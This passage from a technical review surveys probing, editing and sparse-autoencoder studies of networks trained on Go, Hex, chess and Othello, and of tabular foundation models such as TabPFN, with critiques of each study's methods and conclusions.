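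The two networks' keyword scores had a correlation of 0.97. Because both sets of probes used the same comments, this is weaker evidence than it looks that imitation and reinforcement learning lead to the same concepts. A vague word like "up" will score badly on any network, and a word tied to the opening will score well on most. Subtracting each word's score on the raw board before calculating the correlation would remove some of this shared effect.

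As a further control, Tomlin and colleagues probed an untrained copy of the imitation network. Keywords were significantly easier to predict from the trained network (p = 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁶), so training made them more accessible. The small p-value shows that the improvement is consistent but doesn't measure its size.

Probes for most words scored slightly higher on ELF OpenGo, but the two networks also differ in design, playing strength and input. For instance, ELF OpenGo receives part of the game's history, which may help with ko. Ladders were easier to decode from ELF OpenGo, and the imitation network often misplayed them, so for this pattern the probe scores are at least consistent with play.

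### Building Hex boards around a concept

Lovering and colleagues avoided noisy labels in Hex by constructing their own board positions. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The game has no captures or draws. Players learn to recognise useful patterns called templates. The simplest is the bridge, which is two stones of one colour separated by two empty cells that each touch both stones. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other to connect the stones.

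The researchers chose nine such concepts and generated 2,500 boards for each:

1. Place the template somewhere on an empty 9 × 9 board.
2. Add random enemy stones.
3. For a negative example, match the number and kind of stones but scatter those that form the template.
4. For a short-term version of the concept, connect the template to the player's edges, so that using it wins the game. Without these connections, the concept is long-term.

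A probe can't succeed by counting stones, as it might for "fuseki", because positive and negative boards have the same statistics. But many of these boards would never occur in a real game.

To measure selectivity, they trained a second set of probes on control boards, whose cells were all rearranged in the same way. Selectivity should be zero for a linear probe on the raw board, because the probe's weights can be rearranged to match. The same holds on average for an untrained network of this design, because its layers have no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. The method therefore serves as both a raw-input control and an untrained-network control. However, rearranged boards are unlike anything in the network's training, so it may process them poorly for reasons unrelated to the concept.

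Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. Ladders, which exist in Hex too, were easy to decode but had low selectivity. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders occur along the edges and so have few possible arrangements, which a probe can learn even from rearranged boards.

Long-term concepts were easiest to decode from the middle layers and short-term ones from the last layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts depend on more of the board, and so need more layers, or feed directly into the choice of move. Another possible explanation is that the probe for short-term concepts may be decoding who is winning, because scattering a short-term template to construct a board usually breaks a winning connection too. A network trained to predict the result should represent who is winning near its output.

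### Behavioural tests and the role of search

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use each concept. For the bridge, they built 100 boards on which the opponent had just filled one of the two cells. The program won if it filled the other cell and lost if it played anywhere else.

The test positions had to force an immediate decision because AlphaZero gets no extra reward for winning quickly. In one position with a certain win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. On a less urgent board, ignoring the bridge might only mean that the program had found a slower way to win.

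By the end of training, the program could use all seven concepts that help a player connect. The other two concern cells that a player should leave alone, including "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. The program still played such useless moves in 25% of the tests, and these two concepts also had lower probe scores. AlphaZero isn't penalized for a wasted move in a game it still wins, so training does little to make it encode these two concepts.

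Performance on the behavioural tests began to improve before probe accuracy did. AlphaZero's training could explain this. When the opponent attacks a bridge, the search tries several replies, finds that only one prevents a loss, and gives that reply most of its visits. The network trains to predict the moves the search visits most, so it eventually learns to pick the reply without searching. Making the bridge easy to detect in its layers helps the network do this on new boards, and a probe can then decode it. The network's own move choices also passed the tests later than the search's did.

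Search can't be the whole explanation, however, because the search procedure stayed the same throughout training, yet the program passed few tests until about halfway through. The network guides the search, so its estimates must have improved first. The correct move's score also began to stand out before the program regularly chose that move. The network had therefore learned something useful before the probes detected an improvement, though not necessarily the template itself.

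The timing also depends on Lovering and colleagues' definition of an improvement as a 5% rise over the starting value, which they applied to two measures that aren't directly comparable. They did not test whether failing to encode a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. Behavioural tests are still a useful addition to probes, because they can reveal cases where a system finds the right action by search before its network encodes the pattern.

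### Does training on human games change the concepts?

The two Go networks differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of human training data. Chess programs that imitate people offer another way to study it. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, released Maia, a version of AlphaZero trained to predict human moves instead of finding the best ones. Maia has nine networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900.

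*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* (Li, Russek and colleagues, 2026) applied probing methods from work on superhuman chess programs to networks that emulate human play. The probes could also decode human concepts from these networks. Many concepts were easier to decode at higher skill levels, and decoding peaked in earlier layers for simple concepts than for complex ones.

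The later program *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) covers all skill levels with one network. It takes the players' ratings as an input, which affects only its later, attention-based layers. Probes after these layers decoded Stockfish's overall evaluation better at higher ratings, while scores for the bishop pair and for "can capture the queen" stayed flat across ratings. The rating therefore seems to affect the network's broad judgements more than its encoding of simple facts about the board.

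Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on a much larger set of concepts. They probed Maia-2 for 172 that code can label exactly, such as pins, forks and threatened pieces on particular squares. They used positions where the network blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Average probe accuracy was about 96% at every rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at others. Those trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest.

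The information needed to avoid the blunders might therefore still be present at low ratings. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final linear layer, which turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of this gain may come from how they selected the positions. For a concept such as "the piece on e5 is poorly defended", they kept only positions where the best move acts on it, for example by capturing on e5. The retrained layer could therefore improve simply by favouring captures on that square. This would also explain why each version did badly on other concepts. Steering the model without retraining it, by amplifying features related to the concept from a sparse autoencoder, raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

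These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' finding that many concepts become easier to decode with skill. Jiao and colleagues tested only facts about the current board, while Tang and colleagues found that overall evaluation became easier to decode. Maia-2 also uses the same weights for every rating, so what it learns from strong players' games is available when it imitates weak players, which would not be true of separate networks for each level.

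Human concepts can be decoded from networks trained on human games, but also from AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, so training on human games does not seem necessary for this. It is still unclear whether such training changes how strongly a network encodes particular concepts. A direct test would train the same network design once on human games and once by self-play, match the two versions in playing strength, and probe both on the same positions.

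### Expert labels and the score a perfect detector would get

Expert labels for positions are a compromise between casual comments and code. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used them for six strategic concepts, including centre control and knight outposts, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They probed a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their best method was 77% to 86% accurate on standard chess positions, depending on the concept. On Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the same probes reached only 71% to 77%. Accuracy also fell with depth, to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18.

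Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers move away from human concepts. The data support a weaker conclusion, because the drop on Chess960 could come from the probes, which had trained only on standard positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 often scored even lower, but there were only 40 positions per concept. A neural probe did worse than the linear ones throughout, which suggests it had too few examples. Expert labels can also have gaps like those in the Go comments. For example, a position that an expert chose for its knight outpost may contain an open file that nobody labelled.

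A small second set of labels would show how much of a low score is due to such gaps. The rules already provide one for walls, eyes and cuts in Go. Researchers could count how often reviewers mention each pattern when it is present and when it is absent, then calculate the AUROC of a perfect detector, as in the atari example. If a perfect detector would score 0.68, a probe score of 0.68 is no evidence that the network lacks the concept. A probe that scores well above the perfect detector must have learned something about when people mention the concept, beyond whether it is on the board.

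## Transformers trained on game records: Othello, chess and the choice of coordinates

All the game-playing networks described so far receive the current position as input. A language model receives only a sequence of tokens and learns to predict the next one, so it has to infer the situation the text describes. Researchers have created an intermediate case by training the same kind of transformer on lists of game moves. The architecture and training objective are those of a language model, but every square on the board still has an exact label.

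### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill, and its input doesn't state the rules or which squares are neighbours. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, compared with 5.17% for a version trained on about 112,000 games between human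 tournament players and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Memorising games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, even on sequences it could not have seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. On the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the figure of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. The team concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board, but not linearly.

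To test whether the network uses this encoding, they edited it:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game and choose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. Adjust the activations for the latest move, in small steps, until the nonlinear probe reports the new colour.
3. Repeat the adjustment at each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restores the old board from the earlier moves.
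4. Count the legal moves on the edited board, take that many of the network's top choices, and count every illegal move included and every legal move missed.

When judged against the edited board, the network's choices averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can produce, edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the encoded board to choose moves, because it could not have memorised the right answers for impossible positions.

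### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The linear probes failed because of the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then decoded the board almost perfectly from the same network:

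| Labels | Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | One hidden layer | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A small example shows why the choice matters. Let s be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is then s × t:

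| s | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

A linear probe computes a·s + b·t + k, which would have to be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the two middle rows. Adding the first and last rows gives 2k > 0, while adding the middle rows gives 2k < 0, so no choice of weights works. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, for instance as (|s + t| − |s − t|)/2. If t never changes, the colour is s or −s, and a linear probe is enough.

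The same reasoning roughly predicts the 75%. About 53% of squares are empty in an average position, and whether a square is empty depends linearly on the moves. A probe that always recognises empty squares but guesses every disc's colour would be right on about 76% of squares (53% + 47%/2).

"Mine" and "yours" are natural coordinates for Othello because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. AlphaZero's designers built these coordinates into its input, which always shows the board from the side of the player to move, whereas Othello-GPT learned them in training and researchers had to discover them. Tabular models raise a related problem, because the way they encode a quantity can depend on the dataset.

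Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello model and got almost the same result. Their probes were about 75% accurate with colour labels at every layer, and up to 99.5% accurate with "mine" and "yours" labels.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer, instead of adjusting the activations step by step. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the nonlinear method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit. Unlike in the Leela experiments with king safety, the steering directions here came directly from probes, and they changed the output as expected from their labels.

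Probes also decoded which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97%. Subtracting the probe's "flipped" direction for one disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network appears to use this information too.

Nanda and colleagues warn that whether an encoding counts as linear depends partly on the concept a researcher picks. If a network stored the square of a distance, the encoding would look nonlinear to someone probing for distance but linear to someone probing for squared distance. A low linear score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong version of a concept. In Othello, the first sign of this was that a nonlinear probe could recover the information.

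### Decodable boards that edits don't affect

Hazineh and colleagues tested which layers can be edited to change the network's output. They took two possible next moves, ran the network on the second, and edited one layer so that their probe decoded the board that would follow the first. A successful edit should make the output resemble the network's normal output after the first move. Edits succeeded mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no visible effect, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate.

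A network with only one layer chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe decoded roughly 90% of the board from its activations, but editing this board representation had no effect on the network's moves. Similar edits did change the moves of a network with four layers and one attention head per layer.

Part of this result follows from where the edits were made. Whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of squares, so the network needs further computation to turn a changed board into a new set of legal moves. Only the readout follows the last layer, and it cannot do this computation. The failed edit in the one-layer network therefore shows that the board in its final activations comes too late to affect the move, but not how the network computes the move. For the larger network, Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network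 has already extracted the information it uses from it.

The network may also have several ways to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares were correct with the first layer at which the readout would give only legal moves. From about move 30, the midpoint of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each remaining empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to late positions still worked, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the network continues to use the board as well. Hazineh and colleagues found weaker effects late in the game, but they edited one layer at a time, and Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers had little effect.

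### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

Li and colleagues describe the encoded board as a "world representation", and later papers often call it a world model. Editing experiments support this description for individual positions, but a good world model should also treat two games alike if they reach the same board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on tournament games failed to do this. It could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

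Cao and colleagues conclude from this that a network can score almost perfectly on legal moves and board decoding and still rely largely on memorised sequences. However, the tournament version that Li and colleagues trained was not near perfect on either measure. It made illegal moves 5% of the time, and even the best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of its squares. It also trained on less than 1% as many games as the random version, so the difference could come from the amount of data, the habits of strong players, or both. Nanda and colleagues probed and edited the random version, so the challenge doesn't undo their results. It does show that those results may not hold for a network with the same design but different training data, and language models train on text that is more like human games than random ones.

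Cao and colleagues had the random version generate 1,000 whole games by sampling from its move probabilities, and 885 contained no illegal move. They also compared pairs of legal moves from the same position, where one move flipped a certain disc and the other left it alone. The probe's log-odds score for that disc differed by about 14 between the two moves, so the encoded board follows the flipping rule closely.

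Cao and colleagues then replaced single moves with illegal ones and trained linear probes to detect the change. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe that distinguished legal moves from three kinds of violation was 78% accurate, against 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though these are in one sense the easiest to recognise, because they always repeat an earlier token (the four central squares, which start out occupied, have no token). A simple rule is therefore not necessarily easy for a linear probe to read. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information, and the probe may partly detect that a sequence is unlike anything in training.

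In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the result holds for other language models by training seven on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on text often didn't help. On the full set of tournament games, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6% to 13.6%, though it lowered Mistral's from 4.2% to 3.3%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row on tournament games, even those without text pretraining made errors in 22% to 28% of cases.

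Yuan and Søgaard then measured how well a linear map could turn one model's activations into another's. The average cosine similarity after mapping was between 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than probing, but it is weaker, because it compares the models with each other rather than with the true board. Two models could be similar because both encode the list of moves. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games and, on random games, still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so they can hardly have shared an accurate board.

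### Chess960 and a network that reads the position

The 270-million-parameter chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues probed doesn't have to reconstruct the board. Its input is the current position written out as a line of text, followed by a possible move. On Chess960, where the shuffled starting pieces make familiar openings of little use, probe accuracy fell much more for some concepts than for others. These figures are for the best probing method, a sparse concept vector like those used on AlphaZero:

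| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.2% | 7.1 |
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop in probe accuracy on Chess960 as 10% to 20%, but across all three probing methods it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The network's play weakens much more, from a rating of about 2750 in standard chess to close to amateur level in Chess960. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect the network's weakness at Chess960, and not only the use of probes trained on standard chess. Training on both kinds of position restored most scores, but the test set then also contained both kinds, so this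 doesn't show how much accuracy on Chess960 improved.

The two linear methods read only the last token, which represents the move under consideration, and this may explain the fall in accuracy in deeper layers more simply than a drift away from human concepts. Deep in the network, that token has to encode an assessment of the move, and information about outposts or open files may remain in the tokens for the squares. The neural probe read all the tokens and also lost accuracy with depth, but its scores were low throughout, so it is a weak check on this explanation. Training linear probes on the tokens for individual squares would be a better test.

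### Editing a chess position with probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also trained transformers only on records of chess games. The best known is Karvonen's Chess-GPT, which learned from 16 million human games in ordinary chess notation. It almost always predicts legal moves, and linear probes can decode the board from its activations.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) trained a 12-layer model on 94 million chess games, with each move written as a starting square followed by a destination. The model's moves were legal 99.9% of the time. Linear probes for the piece on each square were 78% accurate on the input embeddings and reached 95% in the sixth to eighth layers, then fell to 93% or 94% in later layers.

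Chess is less symmetrical than Othello because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. Davis and colleagues therefore kept the labels "white" and "black", but trained a separate probe for each phase of a move, such as White's starting square or Black's destination. In the toy example, this amounts to holding t constant, which makes colour linear again.

They used these probes to remove pieces from the network's internal board:

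1. Find the square that the network is most likely to name next, and the piece on it.
2. Take the probe's direction for that piece on that square, and scale it to half the length of the normalised activations.
3. Subtract it from the activations while the network runs.
4. Add up the probability that the network now gives to tokens that fit a legal move on the board without the piece.

With no edit, the network put an average of 41.0% of its probability on moves that were still legal, because it often had good alternatives that didn't involve the missing piece. The edit raised this average to 88.8%. The paper calls this an 88% success rate, but the figure is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked. The direction of the edit clearly mattered, since random vectors of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with only 0.05% for probe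 edits.

Davis and colleagues also made edits with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one method, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's features and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream. In the other, they subtracted the average features for positions without a given piece from the average for positions with it. Both methods scored about 41%, almost the same as with no edit. The improvement was statistically significant because there were about 400,000 edits, but it was too small to matter in practice.

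They suggest that SAEs, which train without labels, split the activations into parts that don't correspond to pieces and squares. Another possible cause is that these SAEs were extremely sparse, with an average of only 10 to 20 features active at once, depending on the layer. The edits took place within the first 35 tokens of each game, when most of the 32 pieces are still on the board, so an SAE this sparse can't have a separate active feature for each piece. Cao and colleagues compared their Othello SAEs at around 220 active features. The result is strong evidence for probe edits, but it doesn't rule out better results with other SAEs. SAE features did improve Maia-2's moves in experiments by Jiao and colleagues.

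In the same paper, Davis and colleagues tested whether the network encodes a position similarly when different move orders lead to it. Activations for the same position were more alike than activations for random pairs of positions, and the gap widened steadily with depth, reaching 0.70 in average cosine similarity at the last layer. Davis and colleagues conclude that the encoding depends on the position and not on how the game reached it. But the test included only positions that occurred at least ten times in 200,000 games, so most were probably common openings reached by nearly the same moves. A comparison with similar move sequences that lead to different positions would show how much of the similarity comes from the board itself.

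### Board games as a test for sparse autoencoders

An SAE trained on a language model is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the features it should find. Board games can supply such a list. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Chess-GPT and as many on Othello-GPT, and scored them against properties such as "there is a knight on f3". They used only activations from just before White's moves, which avoids confusing colour with whose turn it is.

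Their first measure, coverage, takes the single feature that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores. F1 is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The second, board reconstruction, can use several features to detect one property. It finds all the features that are at least 95% precise for that property, predicts the property whenever any of them is active, and calculates F1 for the whole predicted board.

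| Measure | SAE on a random network | Best SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features are narrower than the human concept. For example, a feature that is active only when a knight stands on f3 and the king has castled would have 100% precision for "knight on f3". If the king has castled in 30% of the positions with a knight on f3, the feature's recall is 30% and its F1 is only 0.46. Several such features together can still identify most knights on f3. Lin and colleagues found similarly narrow features for tactical ideas in Leela.

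Both measures also showed differences that the usual ones missed. SAEs with 8,192 features scored higher on both than those with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good when judged by sparsity and by how well the network performed with the SAE's output in place of its activations. But neither measure counts useful features that researchers didn't put on the list.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether a high score in chess or Othello predicts a good SAE for a language model, and they list comparable measures for language as an open challenge. Some indirect evidence comes from a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, cited by Davis and colleagues, which found that across 113 datasets, probes trained on SAE features rarely beat strong methods trained directly on the activations. The advantage of ordinary probes over SAEs therefore seems to hold outside board games, but the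 best SAE design for chess may not be the best for text. To find out, researchers could train the same set of designs on a board-game model and a language model and check whether the rankings agree.

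## Tabular models: a quantity whose encoding changes with the dataset

Othello-GPT learned a single game, so its direction for "mine" means the same thing in every list of moves. A network that has to work out its task from the input may not have such fixed directions. Tabular foundation models, which fill in a missing column of a table, are networks of this kind, since the same weights have to handle tables about wine, used cars and hospital patients. The best known is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2, which researchers have probed most.

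### How TabPFN reads a table

Older methods train a new model for every table. TabPFN trained once, on a large collection of synthetic tables generated from random systems of causes and effects. Predictions for a new table then work like this:

1. The user supplies a table of labelled rows, called the context, and a query row whose label is unknown.
2. The network turns each cell into a token of 192 numbers and puts a placeholder in the query row's label cell.
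3. Each of the 12 layers applies attention twice, once between the rows of a column and once between the columns of a row.
4. After the last layer, the readout turns the placeholder's activations into a prediction.

The first step, which the software calls "fitting", changes no weights. Two fits are the same network with two different contexts, much like a language model with two different prompts. If a quantity is encoded differently in each fit, the cause must be the context. In the two training runs that Alain and Bengio described, by contrast, the weights differed.

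### Probing for the coefficients of a formula

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, generated tables that follow the rule

z = αx + βy,

and tried to decode α and β. No cell contains these numbers, but the network needs something equivalent to predict z for a new row.

Gupta and colleagues first made a separate table for each pair of coefficients, ran TabPFN on each one, and trained a single probe on the activations from all the tables. The probe fitted even its training data poorly. In the second set-up, they merged the tables into one and added a column, u, identifying each row's pair of coefficients. They trained probes on single held-out rows, leaving out the token for u. These probes worked well, with r² rising sharply at layer 6 and dropping at the last layer. They conclude that TabPFN has no universal encoding of the coefficients.

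A toy example shows how a changing encoding defeats a shared probe. Suppose one activation, h, stores α for some tables and −α for others:

| Table | True α | Stored value h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 |

A probe trained only on tables 1 and 2 gets weight 1, one trained only on tables 3 and 4 gets weight −1, and both are perfect. For a shared probe, wh + b, the best constant is the average α, which is 2. The total squared error is then

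(w + 1)² + (3w − 1)² + (1 − w)² + (−3w − 1)² = 20w² + 4,

which is lowest at w = 0. The probe ignores the activation and predicts 2 for every table, so its r² is 0. As with black and white discs in Othello, a nonlinear probe could undo the sign change if the network also encoded which sign applied.

Conflicting signs matter more here than different axes. If the quantity were encoded only in h₁ for table 1 and only in h₂ for table 2, a linear probe with weights (1, 1) could read it in both, but it would fail on a new table where the quantity was encoded along a third axis.

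### Other reasons the shared probe could fail

The two set-ups also give the probe different inputs. In the first, the probe gets a layer's activations for the whole table, and each table is one training example. A table with 100 rows and three columns gives 57,600 activations. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit its training data exactly, even if the activations contain nothing useful. A poor fit could therefore mean there was a problem in training the probe, unless the number of tables was very large. Gupta and colleagues report no score for this probe. Using one row from each of many separate tables would make the comparison with the second set-up fairer.

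Rescaling is another possible cause, because TabPFN normalises its input columns. If this includes z, two tables with the same x and y, one with α = 1 and β = 2 and the other with α = 2 and β = 4, are identical after normalisation, and no probe could tell them apart. In the merged table, all the values of z share one scale, so the difference remains.

As Gupta and colleagues point out, the successful probe probably recognises which dataset a row came from instead of decoding the coefficients. The column u determines α, and attention between columns can copy information about u into the other tokens, so leaving out u's own token doesn't hide u from the probe. The probe then only has to memorise a value of α for each u. Even one token has 192 activations, enough for a linear probe to assign arbitrary values to 193 datasets if their activations are sufficiently distinct.

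Hewitt and Liang's random-label control, which was hard to apply to chess, would suit this experiment. Researchers could assign a random number to each value of u and check whether a probe predicts these numbers as well as it predicts α. They could also test the probe on coefficient pairs excluded from its training data.

Gupta and colleagues also tried probes with hidden layers, which scored lower, and they take this as evidence that the encoding is linear. But a probe with hidden layers can closely imitate a linear one, so these probes more likely scored lower because they overfitted or were harder to train.

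### The product in a·b + c

In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues used tables that follow z = a·b + c and probed for the product a·b, which a person would calculate before adding c. Linear probes decoded it well from the middle layers and less well at the end. The researchers conclude that TabPFN follows the mathematical order of operations.

Their other results make this doubtful. The product a·b equals z − c, so once a layer encodes both z and c, a linear probe can obtain the product by subtraction, even if the network never computed it as a separate step. If the network computed the product first, it should be decodable at an earlier layer than z, but in the answer token a, b, c, a·b and z all became easy to decode at layer 5.

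In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) then intervened on a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, in a similar task by switching off one attention head at a time. One head had its largest effect in the first of 18 layers, where it was about five times that of any other head at any layer. On a harder formula with 50 inputs, the same head's effect was largest in layer 16, at 0.074 standard deviations, but it was nearly as large in the first layer, at 0.066.

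Atharva Gupta and colleagues also tried steering TabPFN, but a direction calculated from one set of rows hardly reduced the error on other rows, wherever they added it. They suggest that TabPFN encodes the task in its attention patterns, which depend on the context, whereas earlier research on language models found directions for simple tasks that carry over between prompts. Their evidence is one failed experiment on one task. A fixed direction might also fail because some predictions are too high and others too low, so shifting them all the same way would not improve them all.

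### Decodable at layer 5, visible to the readout at layer 8

In the first version of these experiments, on TabPFN v2, linear probes could decode the final answer from layer 5. Gupta and colleagues then used the logit lens, which applies the network's own readout to earlier layers, and got the right answer only from about layer 8. The layers in between seem to convert an answer already present into the form the readout needs.

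*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) found a similar gap on real data. The study tested six tabular models on 49 classification tasks and trained a separate readout for each layer. These readouts performed well from early layers, while the model's original readout often did as well only in later layers. In TabPFN v2, the distance between rows of different classes rose sharply at layer 5.

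Balef and colleagues trained the extra readouts on synthetic tables and then used them on real ones, so the encoding of the predicted label must be fairly stable from table to table. This is because TabPFN uses the same readout for every table, and training rewards the network for encoding the answer in a form that readout can decode. Training does not require α to have a fixed encoding. A quantity that the network outputs may therefore have a stable direction even if the quantities used to compute it do not.

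### Three models with different layer profiles

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN v2 with two other models of similar accuracy, Mitra and TabICLv2. They trained linear probes to predict each row's class in 49 datasets. For TabPFN v2, whose layers they number from 0 to 11, the average accuracy was:

| Layer | Probe accuracy |
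|---|---|
| 2 | 28.7% |
| 6 | 46.0% |
| 8 | 46.7% |
| 9 | 78.0% |
| 10 | 79.8% |
| 11 | 60.2% |

Always guessing the most common class would give about 50% accuracy, and the full network reaches about 85%. Mitra also peaks at layer 9. By contrast, TabICLv2 compresses each row into a single vector before its main 12-layer transformer. After the first of those layers, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier is already 82.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the full network.

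The late jump fits the way TabPFN v2 appears to make its predictions. At layer 9, the query row attends mostly to a few context rows, and the attention weights act as votes for those rows' labels. If three rows labelled "yes", "no" and "yes" get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the vote for "yes" is 0.7. This voting rule alone is 80.4% accurate. When Biloš and colleagues made layer 9 attend equally to all rows, the network's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 48.8%. TabICLv2 behaves more as if it averaged the final activations for each class and chose the class with the nearest average. That rule is only 52.3% accurate when applied to TabPFN v2, and the voting rule is 47.0% accurate when applied to TabICLv2.

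Several scores before layer 9 are well below chance, so they need another explanation. Biloš and colleagues describe training the probes on context rows, which contain their labels, and testing them on query rows, which contain only a placeholder. A probe could learn to read the label cell and then fail when the label is missing. An appendix instead describes a split within the context rows, but then every test row would contain its label and the low scores would be even more surprising. Balef and colleagues avoided this problem by using only query rows for their probes. The jump at layer 9 may therefore show when query rows begin to resemble context rows of the same class, rather than when class information first appears.

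The probing success in TabICLv2's early layers also needs to be compared with results on the raw input. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the raw tables agrees with TabPFN v2's predictions on about 80% of rows, so TabICLv2's first layers may add little to what is already easy to read from the tables.

### Choosing a layer

A rule for choosing which layer to probe by relative depth is unlikely to hold across fields, since even three tabular transformers trained for the same purpose differ in where information can be decoded. McGrath and colleagues' scores for AlphaZero mostly levelled off halfway through the network, but the probes used by Biloš and colleagues would find almost nothing at that depth in TabPFN v2. Probing the last layer would work for TabICLv2 but would miss much of what is decodable from TabPFN v2 one layer earlier. Probing every layer takes little compute, but researchers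 should choose the best layer on different data from the final test, or the reported score will be too high.

Even at a well-chosen layer, a trained probe depends on what earlier layers do. Biloš and colleagues removed the part of TabICLv2 that compresses rows into vectors and probed the input to its main transformer. The score of a probe trained on the intact network fell from 81.2% to 55.5%, but a probe retrained on the altered network reached 75.2%. Most of the information was still present, but in a form the original probe couldn't decode.

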